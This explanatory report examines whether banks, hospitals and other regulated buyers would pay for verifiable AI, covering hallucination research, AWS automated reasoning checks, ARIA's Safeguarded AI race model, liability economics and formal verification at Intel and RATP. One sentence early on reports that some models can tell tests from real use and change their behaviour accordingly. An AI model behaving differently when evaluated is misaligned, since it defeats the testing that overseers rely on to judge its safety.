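# Could demand for reliability in regulated industries reward verifiable AI designs?

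## The claim that cautious buyers would pay for verifiable AI

An AI system is verifiable if its makers can give evidence of how it will behave before anyone relies on it. In the strongest cases, that evidence is a mathematical proof. A system built this way is an assurable design. Most of the AI that businesses now buy is not built this way. Large language models (LLMs) such as Claude, GPT and Gemini produce text, code or actions, and their behaviour comes from training a neural network on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

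Banks, hospitals, armed forces and infrastructure operators can lose money, licences or lives when software goes wrong. Some people who worry about the risks of AI hope that these customers will therefore pay for systems they can check, and that this demand will lead developers to build more of them. Sceptics answer that the same customers already buy language models and handle the errors by other means.

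### Why language models are hard to vouch for

An engineer can inspect an ordinary program line by line, but a neural network has only connections between artificial neurons, which training adjusts until the network predicts the next word of a text well. To learn how it will behave, a developer mostly has to try it out. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the two usual ways to test a model. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and approve it if few enough answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Either method can expose a fault, but finding none doesn't give much confidence, because customers will phrase requests in ways no tester tried and will build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly.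 Some models can now also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The error buyers hear about most is hallucination, a confident statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

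Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting them, minus two corrections. One is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no model can learn to sort unfamiliar ones, and it will therefore make errors when generating them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least a fifth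 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could in principle teach the model to say when it doesn't know, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing raises a model's expected score.

Hallucinations have become less common, though not everywhere. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that in a test of five models, 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. The rate for the best model of 2024 was also 3.6%.

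Such errors become a business problem when firms have to pay for them. In a regulated industry, the law sets conditions on trading, and an authority can inspect, fine or exclude a firm that breaks them. A liable firm must also compensate the people its errors harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting research with invented court cases that they had believed real, and mentions physicians' worries about malpractice suits. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. These incidents can support the claim that cautious buyers would pay for verifiable AI, since the errors are costly, but they can also count against it, since firms use the models anyway.

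### One bank, three products

Suppose a bank wants software that tells customers whether they qualify for a mortgage. It could buy verifiability in three quite different forms.

A **replacement system** does the job without a language model. The bank's staff write the lending policy as explicit rules (a minimum down payment, a ceiling on debt relative to income), or they fit a scoring model with so few inputs that an auditor can follow each decision. The system gives the same application the same answer every time, but it can't read a customer's email. Replacement systems tend to have low coverage, which is the share of a buyer's tasks that a system can handle.

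A **verified check** tests a language model's output before it takes effect, without replacing the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one, and AWS's *Prove it part 2* uses a mortgage policy as its worked example. The software turns the policy into variables and if-then rules in formal logic, including one about the down-payment percentage. When the bank's chatbot tells a customer that she qualifies, a language model translates that sentence into values for the variables, and a logic program tests the values against the rules. If the test fails, the software gives a reason, which developers can use to steer the chatbot to a better answer, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. Although the logic is exact, the translation isn't, and AWS warns that the model has to guess what a variable represents when its description is vague. That is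 presumably why AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises both "mathematically rigorous guarantees" and an accuracy of "up to 99%".

**Verified output** is output from a language model, usually code, that comes with a proof a machine can check. The bank has a model write the eligibility program and a proof that the program obeys the lending rules in every case they cover. Engineers call this formal verification. A small, trusted proof-checker confirms the proof, and the program then runs without the model. Nobody has to trust the model, because a false proof fails the check. Coverage is again the limit, since people can't write explicit programs for everything they know how to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could program a rule for steering a rocket but not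 the procedure for recognising their own mother.

Each product depends on a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. If the bank writes the wrong debt ceiling into its rules, a flawless proof will confirm that the software applies the wrong ceiling. A mortgage policy is already close to a specification. A power grid is much harder to specify, because the people responsible for it care about what happens in the world and not only about the software's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) therefore also calls for a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond, and the guarantee then depends on that description being accurate.

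Buyers may well want only one of these products, and which one matters because only a replacement system takes sales away from the language-model companies. A verified check is added to a language model the buyer has already bought, and verified output needs a capable model to write it. A boom in verified checks would make banks more comfortable buying LLMs without moving anyone towards a different kind of AI.

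### The objection, and the people who reject it

The claim that cautious buyers would pay for verifiable AI answers a particular objection. Dalrymple sets the ARIA programme three doubts to overcome: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification could not compete on cost, and that even if both problems were solved "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". An applications strand, planned for two to four full teams, exists to refute the third doubt. According to the thesis, an organisation that keeps a verified system in actual production would refute it.

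Dalrymple is optimistic because he thinks unreliability keeps AI out of valuable work. The programme's version of a verified check, which ARIA calls a gatekeeper, would open up "business-critical applications", meaning roughly everything beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales. The thesis proposes to start in fields such as electricity balancing or clinical trials, and one criterion for choosing a field is that unreliability already holds back automation there. This is a sensible way to find a first customer, but a success would show only that such fields exist, not how common they are. A game model in the thesis connects these sales to safety, because rivals' willingness to take the verified path depends on how much it earns. ARIA changed the programme's course in 2025.

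Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a broader version of the claim to Canadian members of parliament. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), Aguirre dismissed the supposed tension between safety and adoption as an industry talking point. Aguirre said the primary barrier to adopting AI systems is that "people simply don't trust them", because companies build one system to do everything, and that tools built and tested for one purpose would bring a large economic gain. Michael Barrett, a Conservative member, replied that demand had driven the products already on the market. Aguirre agreed that this was partly true, but said nobody in schools had asked for software that does students' homework.

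Aguirre gave no figures for the distrust. The proposal would require AI companies, like drug companies, to satisfy an outside authority before selling anything, rather than leaving matters to customers. Another witness at the hearing, the machine-learning professor David Krueger, said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Carchidi (2026) makes this argument at greatest length in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank. Carchidi expects the impact of machine learning to stay "sharply limited" as long as it cannot be used in safety-critical work, where a failure in operation would harm people or the environment. Such work requires both accuracy and consistency, meaning that the same input yields the same output. Language models give these up in exchange for flexibility, whereas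 symbolic systems, which follow rules that people wrote, are accurate and consistent but less flexible.

Carchidi's clearest example is a set of block-stacking puzzles from researchers at Arizona State University. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles but only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every one. The tests date from 2024, so the scores are little evidence of how current models would perform. The difference in guarantees remains more relevant, because planners of that type guarantee correct answers, which a model's high benchmark score can't do.

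Carchidi also considers the argument that machine learning will always make mistakes, so designers should isolate it from the rest of the system. Carchidi answers that a component so isolated that its mistakes cannot matter adds little value. This seems right about full isolation, but it is a weaker objection to a verified check, which lets through any model output that passes.

Cautious buyers have been using well-understood systems for years. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes that chip designs routinely go through formal verification before production, that logical rules handle insurance claims, tax calculations and government benefits, and that simple statistical models help with loan decisions and card fraud. Russell also thought it likely that within a decade the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems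 built on logic and probability. He wrote that before ChatGPT, and so far investment has favoured end-to-end deep learning instead. The older uses are evidence of demand, but mostly for tasks where somebody had already written the rules down, as with a tax code. They are weaker evidence of what buyers would choose for a task like reading a thousand letters.

None of the three advocates of change relies on customers alone. ARIA spends public money, Aguirre wants compulsory approval, and Carchidi asks for $1.5 billion of coordinated US investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. They are better read as claiming that buyers would pay if somebody first built the product, or if the law stopped less careful rivals from undercutting it.

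### The case that buyers will live with error

A bank trains its clerks, has a supervisor check their work, and compensates customers for errors that get through. It does not require proof that a clerk will never misquote a lending rule. The opposing view is that a language model is another fallible worker, and that the bank weighs its reliability against price, coverage and the difficulty of installing it.

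As an invented example, suppose a language-model chatbot saves the bank $10 of staff time per mortgage enquiry but gives a harmful wrong answer once in 500 enquiries, at a cost of $1,000. Errors then cost an average of $2 per enquiry, leaving the bank a net gain of $8. Adding a verified check that costs $1 per enquiry and catches nine errors in ten raises the gain to $8.80. A replacement system that never errs but can handle only 40% of enquiries gains $4. If each error instead cost $100,000, the chatbot alone would lose $190 per enquiry and the chatbot with the check would lose $11, while the replacement system would still gain $4. So a buyer can care a great deal about errors and still choose the chatbot, unless the errors are ruinous or the replacement system can handle most of the work.

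There is also some theoretical support for this side. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, and infers that the practical target is "management and disclosure, not elimination". Carchidi concludes from a similar premise that another technology is needed. A buyer could draw either conclusion, depending on how serious an error would be.

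The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of US workers using general-purpose AI at 30% in December 2024 and 46% by the middle of 2025, and finds productivity gains of 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Carchidi concedes that "unreliability has not deterred usage", though mostly outside safety-critical work, and that organisations have rearranged their work around the models' faults. Some safety-critical work also uses AI despite its faults. Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers in San Francisco with help from remote staff, and the company suspended service for the day in December 2025 when a power cut left a number of cars stuck in the streets. However, Russell cites Waymo as an example of the modular approach, so the cars are not clear evidence that buyers will accept an opaque model.

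This position is weakest where it relies on human review, the usual way of managing errors. A person checks the model's output before anyone uses it, but people tend to defer to machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. In another study, clinicians' ability to spot tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A bank that relies on reviewers may be letting through more errors than its managers think, and the managers could start to worry about those errors after the first large claim.

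### Evidence that would favour each side

A purchase helps decide between the two views only if the buyer had a real choice. The strongest evidence for the claim would be regulated firms paying extra for an assurable design when a language model could do the same task, and continuing to use it after any grant has ended. It would also support the claim if firms required proof of behaviour in their contracts, or excluded language models from some tasks until such proof existed. The opposing view would be supported if the same sort of firm used language models in work that carries liability, with human review or a budget for compensation, and renewed the contract after something had gone wrong.

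Sales of verified checks support the claim that buyers will pay for reliability, but they weaken the hope that wanting reliability will lead buyers to an alternative to language models. The buyers of these checks have bought the language model too.

Slow adoption can have causes other than distrust of AI. A hospital without a language model may be waiting for its IT department, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists institutional friction, the work of integrating new systems, and cost among the things that delay any adoption. Researchers can survey managers about their reasons, but the answers measure stated demand, and a manager can rank reliability first without giving up anything for it. Revealed demand, meaning what firms pay for and keep using, deserves more weight, especially when the verifiable product cost more or did less than the alternatives.

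## What economic theory predicts about such a market

Much of the disagreement over verifiable AI is about how large a few quantities are, and a simple model of one buyer shows which of them matter. Suppose that each task a bank completes, such as answering a mortgage enquiry, is worth v dollars to it. A language model can attempt every task, and a member of staff reviews each answer at a cost of r. The model errs in a share e of its answers, the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and each error that slips through does L dollars of harm. The bank bears only a share b of that harm, since some customers never complain and some of the people harmed were never customers. Per task, the bank can expect to gain this much from the language model:

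v − r − e(1 − c)bL

A replacement system needs no reviewer, but it can handle only a share k of the tasks (its coverage), and it errs in a share e′ of those. Averaged over all the bank's tasks, the expected gain is:

k(v − e′bL)

### One bank's break-even point

In an invented example, a task is worth $20, review costs $3, the model errs 2% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and the bank bears all the harm, L, from each uncaught error. The replacement system covers 40% of tasks and errs on 0.1% of those. Per task, the bank gains $17 minus 0.4% of L from the language model and $8 minus 0.04% of L from the replacement system. The two break even at L = $2,500, where the bank gains $7 from either. If errors do less harm than that, the bank should buy the language model.

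An error in lending or medicine can easily cost $2,500, so the example seems to favor the optimists. But the break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the bank bears only half of the harm, it doubles to $5,000. If a better model errs 0.5% of the time instead of 2%, it rises to $15,000. Makers of replacement systems can lower it by extending what their systems cover, to about $310 at 80% coverage.

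A bank that worries about errors can therefore start by buying a better language model, which is easier than changing technology. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put prices on mistakes, delays and unanswered questions, and compared models on difficult questions from a mathematics benchmark. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, offered the better trade-off once a mistake cost more than one cent. Zellinger and Thomson advise firms that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, because the harm from errors probably far exceeds the cost of running it. If buyers follow that advice, stronger demand for reliability will increase sales of the most advanced language models.

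*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that review is worth paying for only if it costs less than the loss from an error multiplied by the amount review reduces the chance of an error getting through. In the bank's case, review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $187.50. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that a first look catches the obvious errors and that finding the rest takes recalculation or an expert, so going from catching 80% of errors to catching 99% may cost more than reaching 80% did.

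Reviewers can save time if the software shows them where to look. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services. Reviewers had to inspect everything when the tool gave no indication of its confidence, but could inspect just 49% and usually still keep errors below 1% when it cited its sources and stated a confidence for each item. Halving review this way would raise the invented bank's break-even point to about $2,900, provided reviewers still caught as many errors.

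### Adding a verified check

Suppose the bank keeps its reviewers and adds a verified check that costs $1 per task and catches half of the errors they miss. It catches only half because many errors break no written rule. The bank's gain per task becomes $16 minus 0.2% of L.

| Harm per uncaught error | Language model with review | The same with a verified check | Replacement system |
|---|---|---|---|
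| $500 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $7.80 |
| $2,500 | $7.00 | $11.00 | $7.00 |
| $5,000 | −$3.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $15,000 | −$43.00 | −$14.00 | $2.00 |

The check is the best of the three options between $500 and $5,000, which includes part of the range in which the bank would otherwise have bought a replacement system.

A check can also block correct answers, and each blocked answer goes back to staff. For systems that can withhold answers, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets the acceptable error rate at the cost of withholding an answer divided by the cost of an error. If passing an enquiry to staff costs $10 and an error costs $2,500, a bank should accept an error rate of 0.4%. A buyer should want a rate close to zero only if it faces enormous losses from errors or can withhold answers at almost no cost.

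The comparison so far assumes that the bank uses one system for everything, but real banks can use different systems for different tasks. With these numbers, the replacement system is always better on the 40% of tasks it covers, because it needs no review and makes fewer errors. On the other 60%, the language model is worth using if an error costs less than $4,250, or less than $8,000 with the verified check. Above those amounts, the bank is better off having its staff do the work without AI.

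So the two technologies can sell side by side, and a bank that cares more about errors doesn't necessarily move work from one to the other. The opportunity for assurable designs lies in tasks that are too risky for a language model and too varied for today's rule engines. This is consistent with Dalrymple's search for fields where unreliability holds back automation. The size of the opportunity has to be measured, and it shrinks whenever language models improve.

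Averages also leave out the buyer's dislike of risk. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) subtracts a penalty for risk from a project's expected return. The penalty is the standard deviation of the returns multiplied by a number for how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 enquiries a year and can expect 40 uncaught errors, each costing $2,500, for an expected loss of $100,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that loss is about $16,000. But a language model may misread one clause of the lending policy and give a wrong answer to every customer it applies to. If errors arrive in batches of 100, the expected loss is still $100,000, but the standard deviation rises to about $158,000. A cautious bank might pay a lot to avoid that. A rule engine can repeat a mistake just as widely, but an auditor has a better chance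 of finding it by reading the rules.

### Why buyers may not pay for the reliability they want

The model assumes that the bank knows the two error rates, but often the bank has only the seller's claims. The economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, using the example of used cars.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the AI vendors sell a careful system, which is worth $10 per task to the bank and costs $8 to provide. The other half sell a careless one, which is worth $4 and costs $2. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7. The careful vendors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and the bank then pays at most $4 for a careless system, even though it would have paid $9 for the careful one if it could identify it.

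Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this kind. Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time on average and the bad ones, the lemons, 15%. Without information about quality, participants used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, so the market didn't unravel as neatly as the theory predicts.

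Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, although a third of the lemons also scored well. The scores improved participants' results enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants chose better systems but did not use AI more often. Another group had full information but still handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than they could have. People playing for small sums are a poor proxy for a bank's purchasing department, but the experiment suggests that a label does more to help buyers choose between AI products than to persuade people who avoid AI to use it.

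The usual remedy for the lemons problem is certification. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which hygiene grades led diners to choose cleaner restaurants, but also research in which public report cards led healthcare providers to be choosier about patients. For software, a machine-checked proof is an unusually good certificate because the buyer can run the checker instead of trusting the seller. The theory predicts that sellers will volunteer evidence of quality when buyers can verify it and it costs little to provide. Sellers of verified systems should therefore suffer less from the lemons problem than sellers who only claim that their language model is reliable. However, a bank that can't tell whether the proof's specification captures lending law must still trust the seller or pay an expert.

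A second problem is that buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's customers from accidents that harm third parties. Customers who understand a risk will pay less or go elsewhere, so competition gives firms some of the same incentive for safety as liability law. Third parties can't put that pressure on a firm. A bank may lose the applicants it misleads, whereas a utility whose software blacks out a region also harms the customers of every other business there. In the buyer's model, b is lower for the utility, at least before the law intervenes.

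Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. Automation gets cheaper as computing power increases, but the cost of verification depends on human time. As AI systems produce more than people can afford to check, firms profit from deploying them unchecked while other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using one AI system to check another, because the two may share blind spots. This is an argument for formal proof, since a small proof-checker doesn't share a neural network's blind spots. But formal proof needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for much of the work they have in mind.

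Strict liability is the standard remedy for harm to strangers. It makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, which pushes b towards 1. In the worked example, raising b from a half to 1 lowers the break-even point from $5,000 back to $2,500. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the legal scholar Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that anyone who could reduce it but faces no liability will do too little. The bank controls how carefully its staff review answers, and the developer has most influence over how often the model errs. If only the bank is liable, the developer has a reason to improve the model only insofar as the bank will pay for the improvement.

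Strict liability has little effect on a firm that can't pay the damages. A start-up with $1 million in assets that could cause $10 million of damage will act as if b were 0.1, whatever the law requires. Large banks rarely have this problem with routine errors, but small clinics and software vendors might, and almost any firm would in a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance is the textbook answer, because the premium makes the firm pay for the expected damage in advance. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price accordingly, the firm saves money by taking care. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms too small to pay for the damage they cause take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. Trout works for an AI insurer but is fairly modest about what insurance can do here. Trout notes that insured firms may become less careful, and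 that insurers have limited scope to improve safety when customers are the ones hurt, because market forces already encourage firms to protect them. Trout sees more promise in insuring against rare disasters that harm third parties.

For such disasters, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, recommends following the nuclear industry. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. That could make the risk insurable. It would also set b to zero for every buyer in a catastrophe, so a bank or utility would care about catastrophic risk only to the extent that developers passed on their premiums. Demand for assurance would then have to come more from insurers than from customers.

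### Whether liability favours the safer product

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which a provider sells a language model to several competing firms. The model cuts the firms' costs but causes accidents that they have to pay for, and both the firms and the provider can spend money on making it safer. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it can't charge each firm for the full benefit of a safer model. Heavier fines for accidents raise spending on safety, but they also reduce profits and might slow adoption. Making the provider liable instead has similar effects.

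In Tsoy's model, "safety" means more training data for the same language model. Firms can't buy a verifiable alternative, so their concern about accidents can only lead to improvements in the product they already use or a return to working without it. That is a reasonable description of many firms' options, but it limits what we can infer from the result about verifiable designs.

Economists disagree about how strict liability affects the adoption of self-driving cars. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, calibrated a model to the US car market and found that using strict liability to raise long-term safety reduces early spending on safety and slows adoption. In their model, holding makers liable only for negligence encourages early investment without harming long-term safety. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, found that strict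 liability for both drivers and manufacturers makes research spending more efficient and encourages adoption.

One likely reason for the difference is that motorists in the second model can pass their own liability to the manufacturer by buying a self-driving car. Liability raises the seller's costs but can also relieve the buyer of a risk. A bank might likewise pay more for a language model if its developer promises to cover the bank's losses. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. An indemnity lowers b without making the model more reliable, so it competes directly with assurance.

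*Liability for Robots* comes closest to the optimists' prediction. It proposes that people who operate robots, and people harmed by them, should be liable for their own negligence, while manufacturers pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. Manufacturers would then invest in safety research, safer robots would become cheaper, and unsafe technology would disappear from the market. But a manufacturer can also lower its accident rate by testing and retraining an opaque system, and the rule rewards that as much as a proof of safety.

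Verifiable designs may have an advantage when the law depends on what a firm can document. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, shows that the best liability rule for medical AI, which may range from no liability to a warranty, depends on the record a system leaves. Developers design that record, so they can shape the evidence used to judge their own liability. A machine-checked proof would be valuable evidence for a careful developer, but a careless one might prefer a system that leaves little evidence.

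### How big the market must be to change the AI race

Even a healthy market for verifiable AI might be too small to change what the leading developers do. The appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), an earlier version of the Dalrymple thesis, uses a simple model to estimate how big the market would need to be. Two rivals each choose a safe design ("Saf") or mainstream AI ("Main"). For T years, until the most dangerous period is over, a player who chooses Saf uses advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. After that, the player gets AI's full economic value.

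During the T years, safe designs earn a fraction α0 of what mainstream AI would earn. Later money counts for less, by a factor γ for each year of waiting. ARIA sets γ at 1/1.0533, based on a US interest rate of 5.33%. The fraction of AI's total value that a safe player keeps, over all years, is then:

α = γ^T + (1 − γ^T)α0

The first term is the value of everything after year T, and the second is what safe designs earn before then. In ARIA's hoped-for case, T is ten years and α0 is 16.9%. At that interest rate, about 59% of the total value comes after year ten. Safe designs earn 16.9% of the remaining 41%, which adds 7 percentage points, so α is 66%.

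ARIA also assumes that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident that leaves both players with nothing, and safe AI a 0.6% chance. A safe player has a 5% chance of winning a race against a mainstream one. A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10% of the value if there is no accident. With the value of winning safely with mainstream AI set at 1, a player can expect these payoffs:

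| | Rival chooses Saf | Rival chooses Main |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Saf** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses Main** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Racing against a safe rival yields 0.51 because the racer nearly always wins but loses everything to an accident half the time. A player who expects the rival to play safe therefore does better by playing safe too. A player who expects the rival to race does better by racing, since playing safe alone yields only 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt because mutual safety is stable once both players trust each other, but mutual racing is also stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

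With ARIA's other assumptions, the game is a stag hunt if α is above about 51%. Below about 28%, both players would rather race each other than hold back together. In between, it is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula gives these values of α:

| Years of restraint (T) | No early sales | α0 = 5% | α0 = 16.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| 15 | 46% | 49% | 55% |
| 30 | 21% | 25% | 34% |

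In this model, the length of restraint matters much more than the size of the early market. Cutting early sales from 16.9% of mainstream AI's value to 5% lowers α by only 4 points, whereas extending restraint from ten years to fifteen lowers it by 11 to 13 points. With ten years of restraint, cooperation is stable even if safe designs earn nothing in the meantime.

Early sales matter most when α is near the threshold for cooperation, and the programme's stated targets put it there. Dalrymple aims for safe designs to earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value, and for the dangerous period to end in under 15 years. At 5% and 15 years, α is 49%, just below the threshold. Ending the period in 14 years would be enough to reach it, as would earning about 9% for 15 years.

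The 5% is a share of the value of unconstrained AI, so it could be a large sum. Dalrymple looks for application areas that could eventually yield benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If unconstrained AI were worth £1 trillion a year (an invented figure), reaching 5% would take a hundred areas worth £500 million each. Sales of today's verified checks would not obviously count towards the 5%, because in the model, safe designs make accidents very unlikely, and a chatbot filter that tests sentences against a mortgage policy does not guarantee that.

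One early reader of the thesis doubted that a "95% safety tax" would be attractive enough to spread on its own, and thought it would need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. In the model, the tax is 95% only during the years of restraint, and about 38% over the whole future if T is ten years. If both players share ARIA's assumptions and trust each other, neither gains by breaking away, so enforcement isn't strictly necessary.

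Restraint still requires a lot of trust. With the payoffs in ARIA's table, choosing Saf makes sense only if a player thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. If early sales fall to 5%, the threshold rises to 66%. If ten players had to hold back and a single racer could spoil the arrangement, each would have to be about 94% likely to cooperate for a player to be 57% confident that all the others would. Inspections or enforcement could supply some of that confidence, and so could larger sales of safe AI, by making restraint less costly.

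The doubter has a stronger case when it comes to ordinary commercial incentives. For an investor who wants a 15% annual return, only about a quarter of AI's total value comes after year ten. Cooperation would then be stable only if safe designs earned about 34% of mainstream AI's value during the wait. A firm with impatient shareholders therefore needs a far larger early market than a patient government does.

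The result also depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of an accident. In ARIA's hoped-for case, a player who puts that chance below about 34% will race even against a safe rival. If mainstream AI were no more dangerous than the safe kind, no amount of early sales would make cooperation stable. In the model, players choose safety because they fear losing everything, and revenue only makes it easier to wait. A bank choosing a mortgage chatbot has no such fear, because its choice hardly affects the chance of a global accident and no court could make it pay for one.

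## Earlier markets for verified software and interpretable models

People faced the invented bank's choice before language models existed. Since the 1980s, engineers have been able to prove that certain chips and programs meet their specifications, and someone has had to decide whether each proof was worth paying for. In the best-documented cases, we know who paid, roughly how much, and what happened when the pressure to pay eased.

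### Intel and the $475 million bug

In 1994, a mathematician researching number theory got wrong answers from Intel's Pentium processor. The chip looked up part of each division in a table that was missing 16 entries, and five of those gaps could produce an error, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Intel called this "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of mockery it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. *Chips with Confidence* (2016) cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar bug at $12 billion, given the number of chips Intel was selling by then.

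Testing can't rule out bugs of this kind. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues point out in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that a single instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2^160 possible combinations of input values. Before manufacture, Intel can test a chip only in simulation, and the simulation of a whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles per second. All the simulation a large server farm could run amounted to a few minutes of work by the finished processor.

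Intel's alternative was to simulate the circuit on symbols that stand for every possible input, then compare the result with the specification. Intel began with a research project on the Pentium Pro's arithmetic and made the method part of product development with the Pentium 4. For the Core i7, engineers used proof as the main check on the execution cluster, which does the chip's calculations, and dropped most of the usual testing.

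The proof took about 20 person-years. That is less than 2% of the labour for a new processor design, which typically occupies more than 500 engineers for two or three years. If a person-year cost $300,000 (an invented figure), the proof cost $6 million and would pay for itself by cutting the chance of another $475 million recall by 1.3 percentage points. The extra cost was even smaller, because the verification team was only slightly larger than the testing team a cluster normally needs.

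Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest of any cluster. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, and another was in logic that nobody had verified yet. The third was an error in the protocol itself, which the circuit followed correctly.

Intel paid for proof because it had learned what a bug could cost, and one proof covered millions of identical chips. Its customers didn't ask for proof or pay separately for it, and no regulator required it.

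### Trains and aircraft

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, pushed for proof that the software it bought was safe. It had finished validating its first software-based train-control system in the late 1980s when trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Bonvoisin (2016) reports in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that experts then worked through proofs by hand and fixed safety bugs that the tests had missed. In 1993, RATP paid to turn the experts' approach, the B method, into a usable software toolkit. In 1995, it required its supplier, Matra Transport, to use B for the driverless line 14.

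With B, engineers first write a mathematical model of what the software must do, then refine it in steps until it becomes code. Each step generates proof obligations, statements that must be true if the step is correct. A program proves most of them, and people help with the rest. Line 14 needed 27,800 proofs for 86,000 lines of code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) reports that people had to help with 8.1% of them, which took 7.1 person-months. The later shuttle at Roissy airport had nearly twice as much code, but people spent only 4.6 person-months helping with its proofs.

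Those figures exclude the harder work of deciding what to prove. On New York's Canarsie line, writing the requirements in formal terms took 28 person-months, three times as many as the interactive proof.

Line 14 opened in 1998, and by 2016 its software had never needed a modification. Siemens, which took over Matra's business, later used the B method for all its safety-critical train software and judged it no more expensive than conventional methods. Neither source is neutral, since Bonvoisin ran a safety department at RATP and Siemens was selling trains, but RATP and Siemens both kept using the method long after the first contract.

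Other suppliers were less willing. The European railway software standard of 2001 highly recommended formal methods for the most critical software but allowed manufacturers to rely on tests. Procurement law stopped RATP from requiring the B method by name, so its tenders asked for B or a method with "equivalent proving capacity". Some suppliers offered methods that used mathematical models but did not include proofs.

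RATP persisted, buying proof tools that worked on software developed in other ways and supplying them to two manufacturers. From 2010 its own staff began proving suppliers' software after delivery, and Bonvoisin says they found unsafe bugs every time. The first use of the method costs about as much as ordinary validation, but later changes are much cheaper to check. RATP estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall workload by roughly 25%.

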